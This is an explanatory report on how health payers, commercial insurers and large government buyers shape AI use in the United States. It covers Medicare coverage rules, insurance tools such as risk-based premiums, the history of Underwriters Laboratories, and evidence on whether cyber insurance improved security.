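# How Payers, Insurers and Large Buyers Regulate AI

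## What does it mean to say that payers and insurers regulate AI?

Organisations in the United States that use artificial intelligence (AI) depend on other people's money. A hospital needs someone to pay for the scan that an AI program analyses, a software firm needs insurance against lawsuits, and both need customers. These payers, insurers and customers can refuse, or agree only on certain conditions. They include health payers, which pay for care on patients' behalf, such as Medicare (the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over) or a private health insurer; commercial insurers; and large buyers such as the Department of Defense. Some observers regard their conditions as a kind of regulation, and a few rank them above the law.

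*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the strongest version of the claim. It calls insurance "the most important de facto regulator of U.S. AI deployment". The argument rests on the fact that customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot show proof of insurance, so for many firms an activity that no insurer will cover is close to forbidden. CSIS complains that insurers currently regulate "by withdrawal", securing the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies when they could be offering cover to firms that manage AI well.

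Writers on health care and defence make related claims. In *Mental Health Innovation Is Scaling Faster Than Accountability*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Herrera-Jiménez and Millán González (2026) argue that any purchaser of care can make payment depend on independent evidence and safety monitoring, and that "payment policy becomes accountability policy". They see this as a way for countries without a digital health regulator to get some of the effect of one. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement, criticises American military AI policy as "regulation by contract".

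Some advocates of this view have a business interest in it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how AI vendors need insurance to win corporate contracts and need safeguards to get the insurance. All three work with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops the standards and audits that such insurance would use. Their argument shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it makes evidence from people with a smaller financial interest worth looking for.

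Formal regulation means binding rules that a legislature or agency makes to control a product or activity, with legal penalties for breaking them. A de facto regulator changes how others behave by attaching conditions to money or insurance cover, though controlling them is not its legal task. How much de facto regulators now shape AI compared with formal regulation depends partly on how much the law already requires, which differs greatly between, for example, medical devices and office chatbots.

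### Payment, insurance and purchase

Payers that reimburse care can influence the use of AI by withholding payment. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can decide what Medicare covers for the whole country. Where CMS has not decided, the regional contractors that process Medicare claims can decide for their areas. Private insurers apply their own criteria, which often follow Medicare's. Withholding payment affects the doctors and hospitals that bill these payers and, through them, the companies that want to sell AI to those providers.

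Payers can attach conditions only to AI use that someone bills them for. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite a national survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, more than eight million people, had used AI chatbots for mental health advice in 2025. Much of that use happens on general-purpose chatbots that make no health claims, and nobody bills an insurer for those conversations.

Commercial insurers can refuse cover, and they can influence firms in almost any industry. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, says they can require customers to follow a safety standard, audit or monitor them, charge safer customers less, and refuse to pay a claim when a customer has broken the policy's terms. Insurers have no such power over firms that go without insurance, and less over firms rich enough to bear their own losses.

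Large buyers can withhold contracts. This power has the narrowest formal reach because, as Tillipman points out, a contract binds only the parties who signed it. But a very large customer's requirements can have effects beyond its own contracts. The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its requirements "can become de facto rules" well outside military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

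That judgement arose from a dispute between the department and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In January 2026 the department ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. Within weeks, Anthropic's lawyer told a court, at least 100 customers, from drug makers to financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. Powerful customers can therefore push for fewer restrictions on AI as well as for more caution.

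### The vocabulary of insurance

Insurance has its own language, and a small roofing firm can supply an example of each term.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. If a roofer drops a slate through a neighbour's greenhouse, the roofer owes the neighbour for the glass. Liability insurance pays that debt, and usually the cost of fighting the claim in court. In return, the roofer pays the insurer a premium, perhaps $3,000 a year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $1 million and a court awards $1.4 million, the roofer still owes $400,000.

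Underwriting is how an insurer judges a risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. An underwriter assessing a roofer might ask how high the crews work and how many claims the firm has made, then quote a higher premium for tall buildings or refuse to cover the firm. Most policies start from a standard text. An endorsement is a clause added to change that text, for example to extend the roofer's cover to a rented crane. An exclusion is a clause that removes cover. If the policy excludes work with open flames and a blowtorch sets an attic on fire, the insurer owes nothing.

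Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to be careful once someone else bears the loss. An insured roofer might leave a roof uncovered on a cloudy afternoon because the insurer will pay if rain damages the ceiling. Adverse selection happens earlier, when firms decide whether to buy insurance, because those with the worst risks are the most eager to buy it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, emphasizes the good customers who leave. If every roofer pays the same premium, the careful ones correctly judge that they are overpaying and drop out, which leaves the insurer with the careless ones.

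Both problems apply directly to AI. A company may neglect its system once it is insured, and the companies with the riskiest systems will be the most willing to buy insurance. CSIS attributes the difficulty to insurers knowing less than their customers. An insurer mostly does not know which model a customer runs or how closely the customer's staff check the output, so it cannot tell a good risk from a bad one.

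A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. A roofer who owns a van and some ladders has about as much to lose from a $500,000 fire as from a $5 million one, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less than it should. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large companies can be in the same position if the harm is large enough, because insolvency caps what victims can collect. Much of the academic argument over insurance is about whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates.

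### Permission to sell and the decision to pay

The gap between a lawful product and a usable one is easiest to see in medicine, because two federal agencies make separate decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, including some software. CMS decides whether Medicare will pay when a doctor uses it.

CMS's guide for device companies presents FDA authorisation as a milestone on the way to payment. Medicare can cover a service only if it falls within a benefit category in Medicare's governing law and, with limited exceptions, is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. A product authorised by the FDA may not meet the second requirement.

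The agencies can disagree because they use different criteria. The FDA judges whether a product is safe and effective enough to be on the market. Payers also consider whether it works better than what doctors already have and whether the improvement justifies the cost. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* draws this contrast for medicines. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* similarly says that payers weigh comparison with existing care and cost-effectiveness in addition to safety and efficacy. Even a billing code, the number a doctor puts on a claim to identify a service, does not guarantee payment.

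In mammography, payers regulate AI by determining who can easily get a product that is already on sale. Women across the United States can now add an AI reading to their annual mammogram, but without reimbursement from insurers they usually pay $40 to $50 for it themselves, according to a news report that the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) circulated in January. RadNet, a large imaging company, charges $40. Its chief science officer, Greg Sorensen, said the company would have preferred payers to embrace the technology from the start.

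A recent reform brings FDA authorisation and Medicare coverage closer together, though they remain separate decisions. In April 2026, CMS and the FDA announced RAPID, a pathway for certain "breakthrough" devices, which already qualify for faster FDA review (CMS, 2026). The two agencies agree with the developer beforehand on the evidence that both will use. CMS then issues a proposed coverage decision on the day the FDA authorises the device, and CMS (2026) estimates in a fact sheet that national coverage could begin as soon as 60 days later. Coverage is still not automatic, because the public can comment on the proposal and CMS keeps its discretion over the result (Latham & Watkins, *CMS and FDA Announce New RAPID Program for Medicare Coverage*).

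### Why "de facto" needs care

CMS is an unusual case among payers because it is part of the government and makes binding rules, some of which formally regulate AI. Rupe (2024) reported in *CMS: MA insurers can't use algorithms to deny care* that in early 2024 CMS told the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans (a privately managed form of Medicare) that an algorithm may support a decision about care but may not be the basis for denying it. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) lists CMS beside the FDA as one of three federal agencies that regulate AI tools in health care.

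Another part of the agency's work is de facto regulation. When CMS decides what to pay for a scan that software has analysed, the rule governs Medicare's spending. If a developer then runs a better trial to win coverage, or a hospital drops the tool because the rate is too low, the effect on AI is a side effect, although officials may well foresee it and want it. In its proposed fee schedule for 2027, CMS asks, "What are the payment implications of including technology in primary care?" *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, suggests that the answer could have large side effects on how doctors train and how many people clinics employ.

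Private insurers do not regulate independently of government either. State insurance commissioners review the exclusions that insurers want to add to standard business policies, though they concentrate on solvency and consumer protection and do not usually direct which risks an insurer takes. Fire safety, one of the precedents that CSIS cites, also combines private and public power. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and the association still drafts model codes. Those codes have no legal force until states and cities adopt them, after which insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces them. Fire safety therefore depends on legislatures and building inspectors as well as insurers.

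Whether insurers and buyers should have this influence is a separate question. CSIS concedes that underwriters are not accountable to voters and need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses, but replies that laws on fast-moving technology tend to stall or arrive out of date. Tillipman is more critical of procurement, where officials and a single company can settle questions about surveillance and weapons that she thinks Congress and the courts should decide. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, accepts that insurers can improve AI safety but warns against leaving the job to them, because small firms could find cover too expensive or impossible to get.

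### Use, paperwork and behaviour

"Regulates AI" can describe three quite separate effects, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence of another.

A condition can change whether anyone uses AI at all. An exclusion can scare a company out of launching a chatbot, and a Medicare payment can make a scanning tool profitable. Economists of law call this a change in the level of activity, as distinct from the level of care. Trout's example is how many miles someone drives, as opposed to how cautiously they drive each mile. Changes in activity and care can have opposite effects on the number of errors. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans a month and misses something in 2% of them, or 20 scans. If a new payment triples its use and a testing requirement halves its error rate, the program is safer per scan, but the misses rise to 30. Whether patients gain depends on who would otherwise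 have read the extra 2,000 scans, and how well.

A condition can also change the paperwork and oversight around a system, such as the written policy, the risk assessment, the answers on the insurer's form, or the committee that meets every quarter. These changes can lead people to find and fix faults, but they can also be all that happens, which is why sceptics of regulation by insurance complain of box-checking. Formal rules have the same weakness. In health-AI policy, expectations about documentation and oversight are accumulating faster than clear, enforceable rules for particular uses, according to the January 2026 survey in *Mapping AI regulation in health care*.

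Finally, a condition can change how the system behaves, including how often it is wrong, what it refuses to do, and when it hands a case to a human. This effect matters most for safety, and it is the hardest to demonstrate because someone has to measure the system before and after. Some purchase conditions target behavior directly. In its January 2026 memo, the Defense Department asks for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Tillipman reads this wording as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as the terms of its contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian side of government, has drafted a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing a request based on the supplier's discretionary policies.

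## How can an insurance policy make a company more careful?

Economists have traditionally expected insurance to make companies less careful, a problem called moral hazard. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue disputed this in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than government does. An insurer pays when its customers have accidents, sees far more accidents than any one customer, and loses money if it misjudges which precautions work. A government agency does not pay for the harm caused by a bad standard it sets.

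### The insurer's tools

A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer must pay before the insurer pays anything. A roofer with a $5,000 deductible would pay the first $5,000 of any rain damage, and so still has a reason to cover an open roof before it rains. Copayments, where the customer pays a fixed share of each loss, have a similar effect.

An insurer can reward care directly through risk-based premiums. It asks detailed questions, sometimes surveys the site, and charges careful customers less. It can also raise or lower a firm's premium according to the firm's own past claims, which is called experience rating. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare a risk-based premium to a tax on risk. The firm pays roughly the cost of the harm it can expect to cause, and decides for itself which precautions cost less than they save. They cite some direct evidence that experience rating has made workplaces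 safer, especially at larger firms.

Insurers can also monitor customers after the sale. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Monitoring can make drivers safer too. Trout cites an American study of car insurers that offered drivers a possible discount if they agreed to be monitored. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30% safer.

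A blunter tool is to make cover conditional on a particular safeguard. This suits an insurer that can check whether the safeguard exists but can't measure how careful the customer is overall. Many insurers combine conditions with advice. For example, pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and tell its owner what to fix. If the customer won't comply, the insurer can refuse cover. Refusal matters most when the customer needs insurance to do something. In most American states it is illegal to drive without insurance, and few people can get a mortgage on an uninsured house.

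Some precautions protect people other than the person who pays for them, so individuals buy too few. A fire-resistant house makes the neighbours safer, but they don't contribute to the cost. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that an insurer covering most of the street gains from all of that protection. The same reasoning explains why insurers write safety codes and pay for research. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. The insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

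Insurers use the last tool after an accident. Checking every answer on every application would be expensive, so they often accept the answers and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If an insurer finds that a customer misstated something important, it can cancel the policy and pay nothing. This threat encourages honest applications at little cost, though Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that an insurer could abuse it by asking vague questions to give itself an excuse to refuse claims later. They expect courts to punish the worst offenders.

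### A worked example

Suppose a firm runs a system with a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. The firm could halve that chance by spending $600,000 a year, which is worthwhile because it would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year (1% of $100 million). But the firm has only $30 million in assets, so if the accident happens, it loses the $30 million and the victims go uncompensated for the other $70 million.

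The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost under different arrangements. It assumes that the firm cares only about average costs and that the insurer charges only enough to cover expected claims, not overheads or profit.

| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $600,000 | $900,000 | Skips it |
| Full cover, risk-based premium | $2 million | $1.6 million | Takes it |
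| Full cover, flat premium | $2 million | $2.6 million | Skips it |

Without insurance, the precaution saves the firm 1% of $30 million, or $300,000, which is half its cost. With full cover and a risk-based premium, the precaution cuts the premium from $2 million to $1 million, so the firm buys it. With full cover and a flat premium, it saves the firm nothing.

A flat premium can therefore be worse than no insurance. If another precaution also halved the risk but cost only $200,000, the uninsured firm would buy it to save $300,000, but the firm with the flat premium would not. Adding a deductible may not help enough. With a $10 million deductible, halving the risk would save the firm only $100,000 a year, and the deductible would have to reach $60 million, more than the firm has, before the original precaution paid for itself. It would work if the insurer inspected the system, refused cover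 unless the precaution was in place, and charged $1 million.

But the firm would not choose to buy full cover. Its expected cost is $600,000 a year without insurance and $1.6 million with insurance and the precaution. The owners gain nothing they want from the extra $1 million, which pays for a precaution that mainly protects other people and for compensation the victims would otherwise never have received. The victims would be $1.4 million a year better off, so society would gain $400,000 overall, but the firm would have to pay the extra $1 million.

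Someone else, such as a customer, a lender or a legislature, therefore has to insist on enough insurance. If a customer demands $20 million of cover, an accident would use up that cover plus the firm's own $30 million. The precaution would save the firm 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, which is still less than it costs. The requirement would compensate some victims without making the system safer. The precaution saves the firm more than it costs only if the cover exceeds $30 million.

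Precautions cost a judgment-proof firm slightly less than they appear to, because if an accident bankrupts the firm, it would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. In this example, with a 1% chance of an accident after the precaution, the difference is worth about $6,000 a year. Trout reviews research on oil drilling and other environmental hazards, which finds strong evidence that firms with few assets do take too little care and that compulsory insurance can improve the outcome.

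### When insurance does better than no insurance

In a framework for AI, Trout tries to identify when real insurers behave like the one with the risk-based premium. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the answer, but says that the company did not fund the research and that it was finished before the job began. The framework uses a measure Trout calls the net regulatory effect, which is the reduction in harm from an insurer's efforts minus the harm added by moral hazard.

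Insurance can have a positive net effect only if the firm's incentives were already flawed. If the firm in the example had $200 million instead of $30 million, it would take the precaution without insurance because it would bear the whole loss itself. An insurer could at best preserve that incentive. Trout lists other causes of flawed incentives, including races for market share, the hope of a government bailout, and overconfident managers who neglect rare disasters. Insurers have less to add when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than when the victims are outsiders.

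Whether insurers then do any good depends on four things.

Insurers make little effort to influence households, which are numerous, varied and bad at supplying data. A manufacturer, by contrast, can document its designs and quality checks, and a large policy justifies the cost of sending an engineer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

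Insurers do best when the law is stable and losses show up soon after the mistakes that caused them. When a risk is new, they often sell small policies and learn about the risk from the claims that follow. The size of the possible loss also matters. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution had weak or even harmful effects, while cover for rare, severe events such as storage-tank leaks appeared to reduce harm.

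Another problem with liability insurance is that an insurer can reduce its losses without reducing injuries. A 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims and similar lawsuits mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued, and did much less to promote a healthy workplace. Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and sees strict liability as part of the remedy. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the firm was careless, so clever record-keeping is less useful as a defence and preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

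Nearly all the well-known cases of insurance making companies more careful involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. A mutual's policyholders share the savings from fewer accidents, know their industry, and can put pressure on a careless member. Insurers that specialise in one industry can also make companies more careful, even when outside investors own them.

Competition can discourage insurers from improving safety. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium and take the business. Studies, including one of Swiss housing insurance, suggest that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Trout notes an exception where victims must prove negligence. Courts in such cases tend to compare the defendant's conduct with normal industry practice, so a monopoly liability insurer might not want that practice to become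 safer, since this would make its other customers easier to sue.

### The sceptics

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make the best-known case against the idea that insurance makes companies more careful. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but object that proponents compare insurance with inspections to insurance without them, rather than to no insurance. Insurance can make a firm careless, and the insurer's inspections may undo only part of the damage. There would then be fewer accidents than with insurance and no inspections, but there may still be more than with no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control and think most insurers' efforts amount to little more.

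The sceptics make the same argument about deductibles, which they regard as simply the uninsured part of a loss. Trout half agrees, but replies that even a small deductible can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour, citing an experiment by the research organisation RAND in which families paid differing shares of their medical bills. That is a good reason for insurers to use deductibles, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a firm that bears the first part of a loss has no more reason to be careful than one that bears all it can pay. The sceptics seem to be right about deductibles. Risk-based premiums and enforced conditions are different, because they can give a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to be careful than it had before.

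Abraham and Schwarcz also stress that a customer who becomes safer may move to a rival insurer, or even decide that it no longer needs insurance. Trout replies that compulsory insurance stops customers from leaving the market, and that a mutual or a single specialist insurer keeps more of the benefit of its own research. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be effective, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how often the right conditions occur.

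Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, have since applied the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They expect insurers to struggle to measure how safe a company's AI is, and so to set premiums by revenue or industry, as they say cyber insurers have mostly done. A careful firm would then pay the same as a careless firm of the same size, as under the flat premium in the worked example.

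Trout answers that a crude premium can still affect how much of a risky activity takes place. Suppose the system in the example earns $1 million a year before accident costs. Without insurance, the firm would keep running it because its own expected losses are only $600,000. A flat premium of $2 million would lead the firm to shut the system down, which is the right result because the system costs society $1.6 million a year even with the precaution. The argument works only if the firm must insure, and a flat premium does not reward a firm that wants to keep its system and make it safer.

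*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) makes a more radical criticism: the insurance industry as a whole has a long-term interest in keeping risk in the world, and sometimes in increasing it, because a world with no accidents would need no insurers. Each insurer still gains in the short term when its own customers have fewer accidents. Insurers would have to act together to pursue the long-term interest, as they did to build the institution that supporters of regulation by insurance cite most often.

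### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

In 1892, fire insurers considered refusing to cover Chicago's upcoming world's fair. Its builders had run miles of untested electrical wiring close to walls of jute and plaster. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the threat led the fair's director of works, Daniel Burnham, to strengthen the fire brigade and the water supply and adopt stricter inspections. The insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked for fire insurers in Boston, to examine the wiring. They issued the policies partly because of his inspections.

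According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire. But twelve firemen died when the Cold Storage Building burned in the summer of 1893, and an investigation blamed a badly designed smokestack.

Merrill had earlier proposed that his Boston employers test electrical equipment before it went on sale, and they had turned him down. In 1894, with money from Chicago's insurers and some manufacturers, he opened a laboratory above a fire station. It had $350 of equipment, and in 1895 it completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. After Merrill and a colleague published early reports criticising some of the standard sprinklers, the manufacturers visited the pair and began making the suggested improvements.

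In 1906 the laboratory, by then called Underwriters Laboratories, began to label individual products that met its standards. To earn a label, a manufacturer had to submit samples, pass the tests and accept regular factory inspections. About half the products submitted passed, and manufacturers paid whether or not theirs did.

Trout's conditions help explain why insurers were able to bring about these changes in products. The laboratory dealt with manufacturers, who could redesign a switch, rather than with millions of householders. A faulty switch can burn a building down soon after someone installs it, so insurers learned quickly which products were dangerous. Insurers also paid for the laboratory jointly through their trade association, which reduced the risk that one company would do the research and its rivals would benefit. It is harder to know how many fires the laboratory prevented,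 because cities were adopting electrical and building codes at the same time, and the laboratory's findings contributed to those codes.

The insurers' financial role ended in 1917, when Underwriters Laboratories separated from their trade association and came to rely on manufacturers' fees. One reason for tension was that a senior figure at the association wanted to keep it out of lawsuits over products the laboratory had judged. Courts can still hold an insurer responsible for safety services it provides badly, and Trout notes that this discourages insurers from offering them.

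People who want private auditors to check AI models often cite the laboratory as proof that a company can pay for its own inspection and still get an honest one. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues instead that the laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to insurers, who paid when it was wrong. Manufacturers' fees have worked since then, Weil argues, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a label they can trust. Much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who aren't the developer's customers, and their preferences give the developer no reason to choose a strict inspector. The dates complicate Weil's account a little, because manufacturers were already paying for tests before 1917, and the label spread fastest after insurers stopped funding the laboratory, from fifty million labels a year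 in 1915 to fifty million a month by 1923.

### Asbestos

The laboratory's first test, on 24 March 1894, was of asbestos paper. Merrill found that it was fireproof, as the maker claimed, but was not an insulating material. In the following decades, Underwriters Laboratories and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. According to Underwriters Laboratories' own history, the material saved many lives from fire but proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it. Fire insurers had little reason to look for that danger, because lung disease did not appear in their claims.

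Harm from asbestos appeared in liability insurers' claims decades late. Many liability policies of the mid-twentieth century were occurrence-based, meaning they covered harm from events during the policy year no matter when the victim sued. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought enormous numbers of lawsuits years later, and insurers had to pay under policies they had priced long before. Trout treats asbestos as the most famous case of a risk that insurers failed to manage.

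None of the usual tools could have worked well. A deductible has no effect on a company that has since closed. Experience rating cannot correct a firm's behaviour if the first claim arrives twenty years after the mistake. Some scholars also suspect that underwriters have a reason to set premiums too low for slow-developing harms, because they get credit for the sale and their successors deal with the losses.

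Insurers can protect themselves from unexpected late claims with claims-made policies, which cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. But these policies give the insurer little reason to care about harm that will surface after the policy expires. The firm that caused the harm still owes the damages if it still exists.

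## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, such as the cost of restoring systems, lost business, and lawsuits by people whose data a company failed to protect. Insurers often learn of these losses far sooner than they learned of losses from asbestos. Ransomware attackers, for example, lock a company's files and tell the company straight away because they want a ransom. Insurers therefore had a good chance to find out which precautions work and to require them.

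Both sides of the debate over AI insurance treat cyber insurance as a preview because it is the most recent case of insurers covering a fast-changing digital risk. The evidence suggests that insurers pushed customers to adopt a few safeguards, mostly after heavy losses. There is much less evidence on whether those customers then suffered fewer attacks.

### From breach notices to ransomware

One insurer sold cover for computer systems in the late 1970s, but the modern market grew out of a privacy law. In 2002, after a breach exposed information about thousands of state employees, California became the first state to make companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that customers then sued, and insurers began selling policies that paid the legal costs. In a 2015 survey it cites, the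 average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and only $170,000 on notifying people. Companies could still keep most other kinds of attack secret, so insurers had little data on those and at first sold little besides data breach cover.

The federal government hoped that cyber insurance could do more than cover legal costs. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited 60 people, 10 of them from insurance companies, to discuss what was holding the market back. One hope, according to the department's report on the discussions, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), was that insurers would work out which safeguards were effective and charge less to companies that adopted them. Finan, who had led this work at the department, told Congress in *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management* (2016) that officials took fire insurance as their model and wanted insurers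 to identify the cybersecurity equivalent of sprinklers. Finan said of the insurers that "they are not there yet".

Underwriters told the Department of Homeland Security that they no longer sent applicants hundreds of technical questions and usually asked 20 to 25 basic ones, to screen out only the worst-prepared companies. They also wanted a shared, anonymous collection of incident reports so they could see which safeguards had failed. By September 2015, a working group of insurers and corporate security officers had agreed on 16 kinds of information to put in it. The department never planned to build the collection itself, and in December 2020 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, was still "facilitating dialogue" about the idea, according to the agency's *Cybersecurity Insurance* web page.

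Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up. Insurers also became stricter about security. Trout writes that they now broadly agree on requiring endpoint detection and multi-factor authentication (MFA). Endpoint detection is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. MFA makes people prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code from a phone, as well as with a password.

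Competition helps explain why this took so long, since an underwriter who insists on MFA can lose the sale to one who doesn't. Trout and colleagues think that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, should have pressed for minimum standards earlier. They suggest this could have spread MFA sooner and limited the surge in ransomware losses.

It is unclear how much credit insurers deserve for the spread of multi-factor authentication (MFA). Riedenstein says it became standard because insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s. But insurers seldom asked about it on the American application forms that researchers have examined, which date from 2007 to 2017. By the time insurers were requiring it, others were too. In May 2021, for example, President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it within 180 days.

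### What insurers charged for

The best public record of how insurers priced cyber risk is the policies, application forms and pricing formulas that many insurers must file with state insurance commissioners. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) examined 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017.

The filings contained 69 different pricing formulas. In 19 of them, the insurer charged a flat rate, sometimes adjusted for a broad category of hazard. In another 11, it considered factors such as the customer's size, industry and past claims, but not its security. In the remaining 39, or 57%, it also used the customer's answers to security questions.

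Slides by Romanosky and colleagues reproduce sample pricing tables that, combined, give a rough idea of the incentives, although they may come from different insurers. A company with $200 million in assets starts with a base premium of $7,000. Choosing a $5 million policy limit multiplies this by 2.987, and being in health care multiplies it again by 1.2, which brings the premium to about $25,100. The insurer then asks whether the company has a written security policy and whether it reviews it at least once a year. Two yeses multiply the premium by as little as 0.8 and two noes by as much as 1.2, so the final price could range from about $20,100 to $30,100.

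A possible saving of $10,000 is a good reason to write a security policy and review it every year, but little reason to do more, since the company gets the same discount whether or not its staff follow the policy.

Insurers also had little basis for their numbers. In 56 of the filings, they explained to the state how they had set their prices. Some used published surveys, some copied competitors, and some borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance. One reported no claims in three years. Another wrote that it had set the customer's share of each loss at "what we believe to be an appropriate level", which the slides describe as guessing.

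These filings are good evidence of what insurers rewarded, at least on paper. They are weaker evidence about the biggest customers, because insurers sell much of the cover for large or unusual risks in a separate market where they don't have to file their prices. The filings also end before the ransomware surge, and they can't show whether any company improved its security to get a discount.

### Did the safeguards reduce attacks?

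*Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) reviews studies that asked people in the industry whether insurers make demands. Security professionals interviewed in Sweden said that insurers there do require safeguards, and a British study reached a similar but less definite conclusion. Other researchers agree that insurers have raised their standards, but warn that some businesses can no longer get cover. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what insurers demand, but a poor way to learn whether those demands prevent attacks, because a security manager can't observe the attacks that would have happened otherwise.

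Adriko and Nurse collected 68 application forms from American, British and Australian insurers, dated 2016 to 2023, and compared the questions with three well-known security standards. They found that the forms covered some areas reasonably well but too little overall, especially on governance and on how a company would respond to and recover from an attack. The study measures what insurers ask about, and it assumes that the standards describe good security.

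An earlier study of 24 cyber insurance forms, which Adriko and Nurse set out to update, found that insurers focused on safeguards against the losses they would have to pay for, such as backups, encryption and defences against malicious software. They focused less on secure configuration, which means setting up computers to be hard to break into, for example by switching off unneeded features.

Insurers' neglect of automated hardening, which applies secure settings to a company's systems automatically, looks like a mistake in light of the best-known study linking safeguards to incidents. Marsh McLennan (2023), which owns one of the world's largest insurance brokers, compared 12 safeguards using customers' answers to its own security questionnaire. Companies that used automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Insurers had been most likely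 to require endpoint detection, MFA and tight control over administrators' accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*.

The figure of nearly six is a correlation and probably overstates the effect of hardening, because a company that has automated its security settings is likely to have a capable IT department that does many other things well. The customers also reported on their own security, and Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance and advice on cyber risk, has a commercial interest in the results.

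Measuring security from the outside removes the problem of customers misreporting it. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not. It found a statistically significant correlation between incidents and security measurements by Bitsight, which sells them. This suggests an insurer can tell good risks from bad ones without relying on a form. The correlation doesn't show that making a customer improve its score would prevent an attack.

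The most recent figures come from the cyber insurer At-Bay. According to Help Net Security, its 2026 report draws on more than 100,000 policy years of claims (a policy year is one customer insured for one year) and shows claims becoming 7% more frequent in a year. The increase suggests that insurers haven't solved the problem, but it doesn't show whether their requirements help. Attackers may have become more active, and the increase might have been larger without those requirements.

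Insurers could produce much better evidence from their own records. Policies come up for renewal throughout the year, so a safeguard required from 1 January would apply to some customers months before others. If both groups had similar claims beforehand, fewer claims among the customers who faced the requirement first would be fairly good evidence that it worked.

### What happens when the answer is false

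An insurer that requires multi-factor authentication (MFA) usually checks for it by asking on the application form. If the answer is false, the insurer can ask a court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed.

In July 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, asked a federal court to rescind a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA). After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers investigated the claim and told the court that the company had used MFA only to protect its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not its servers. In August the manufacturer agreed to rescission, which left it without cover for that attack or any other under the policy.

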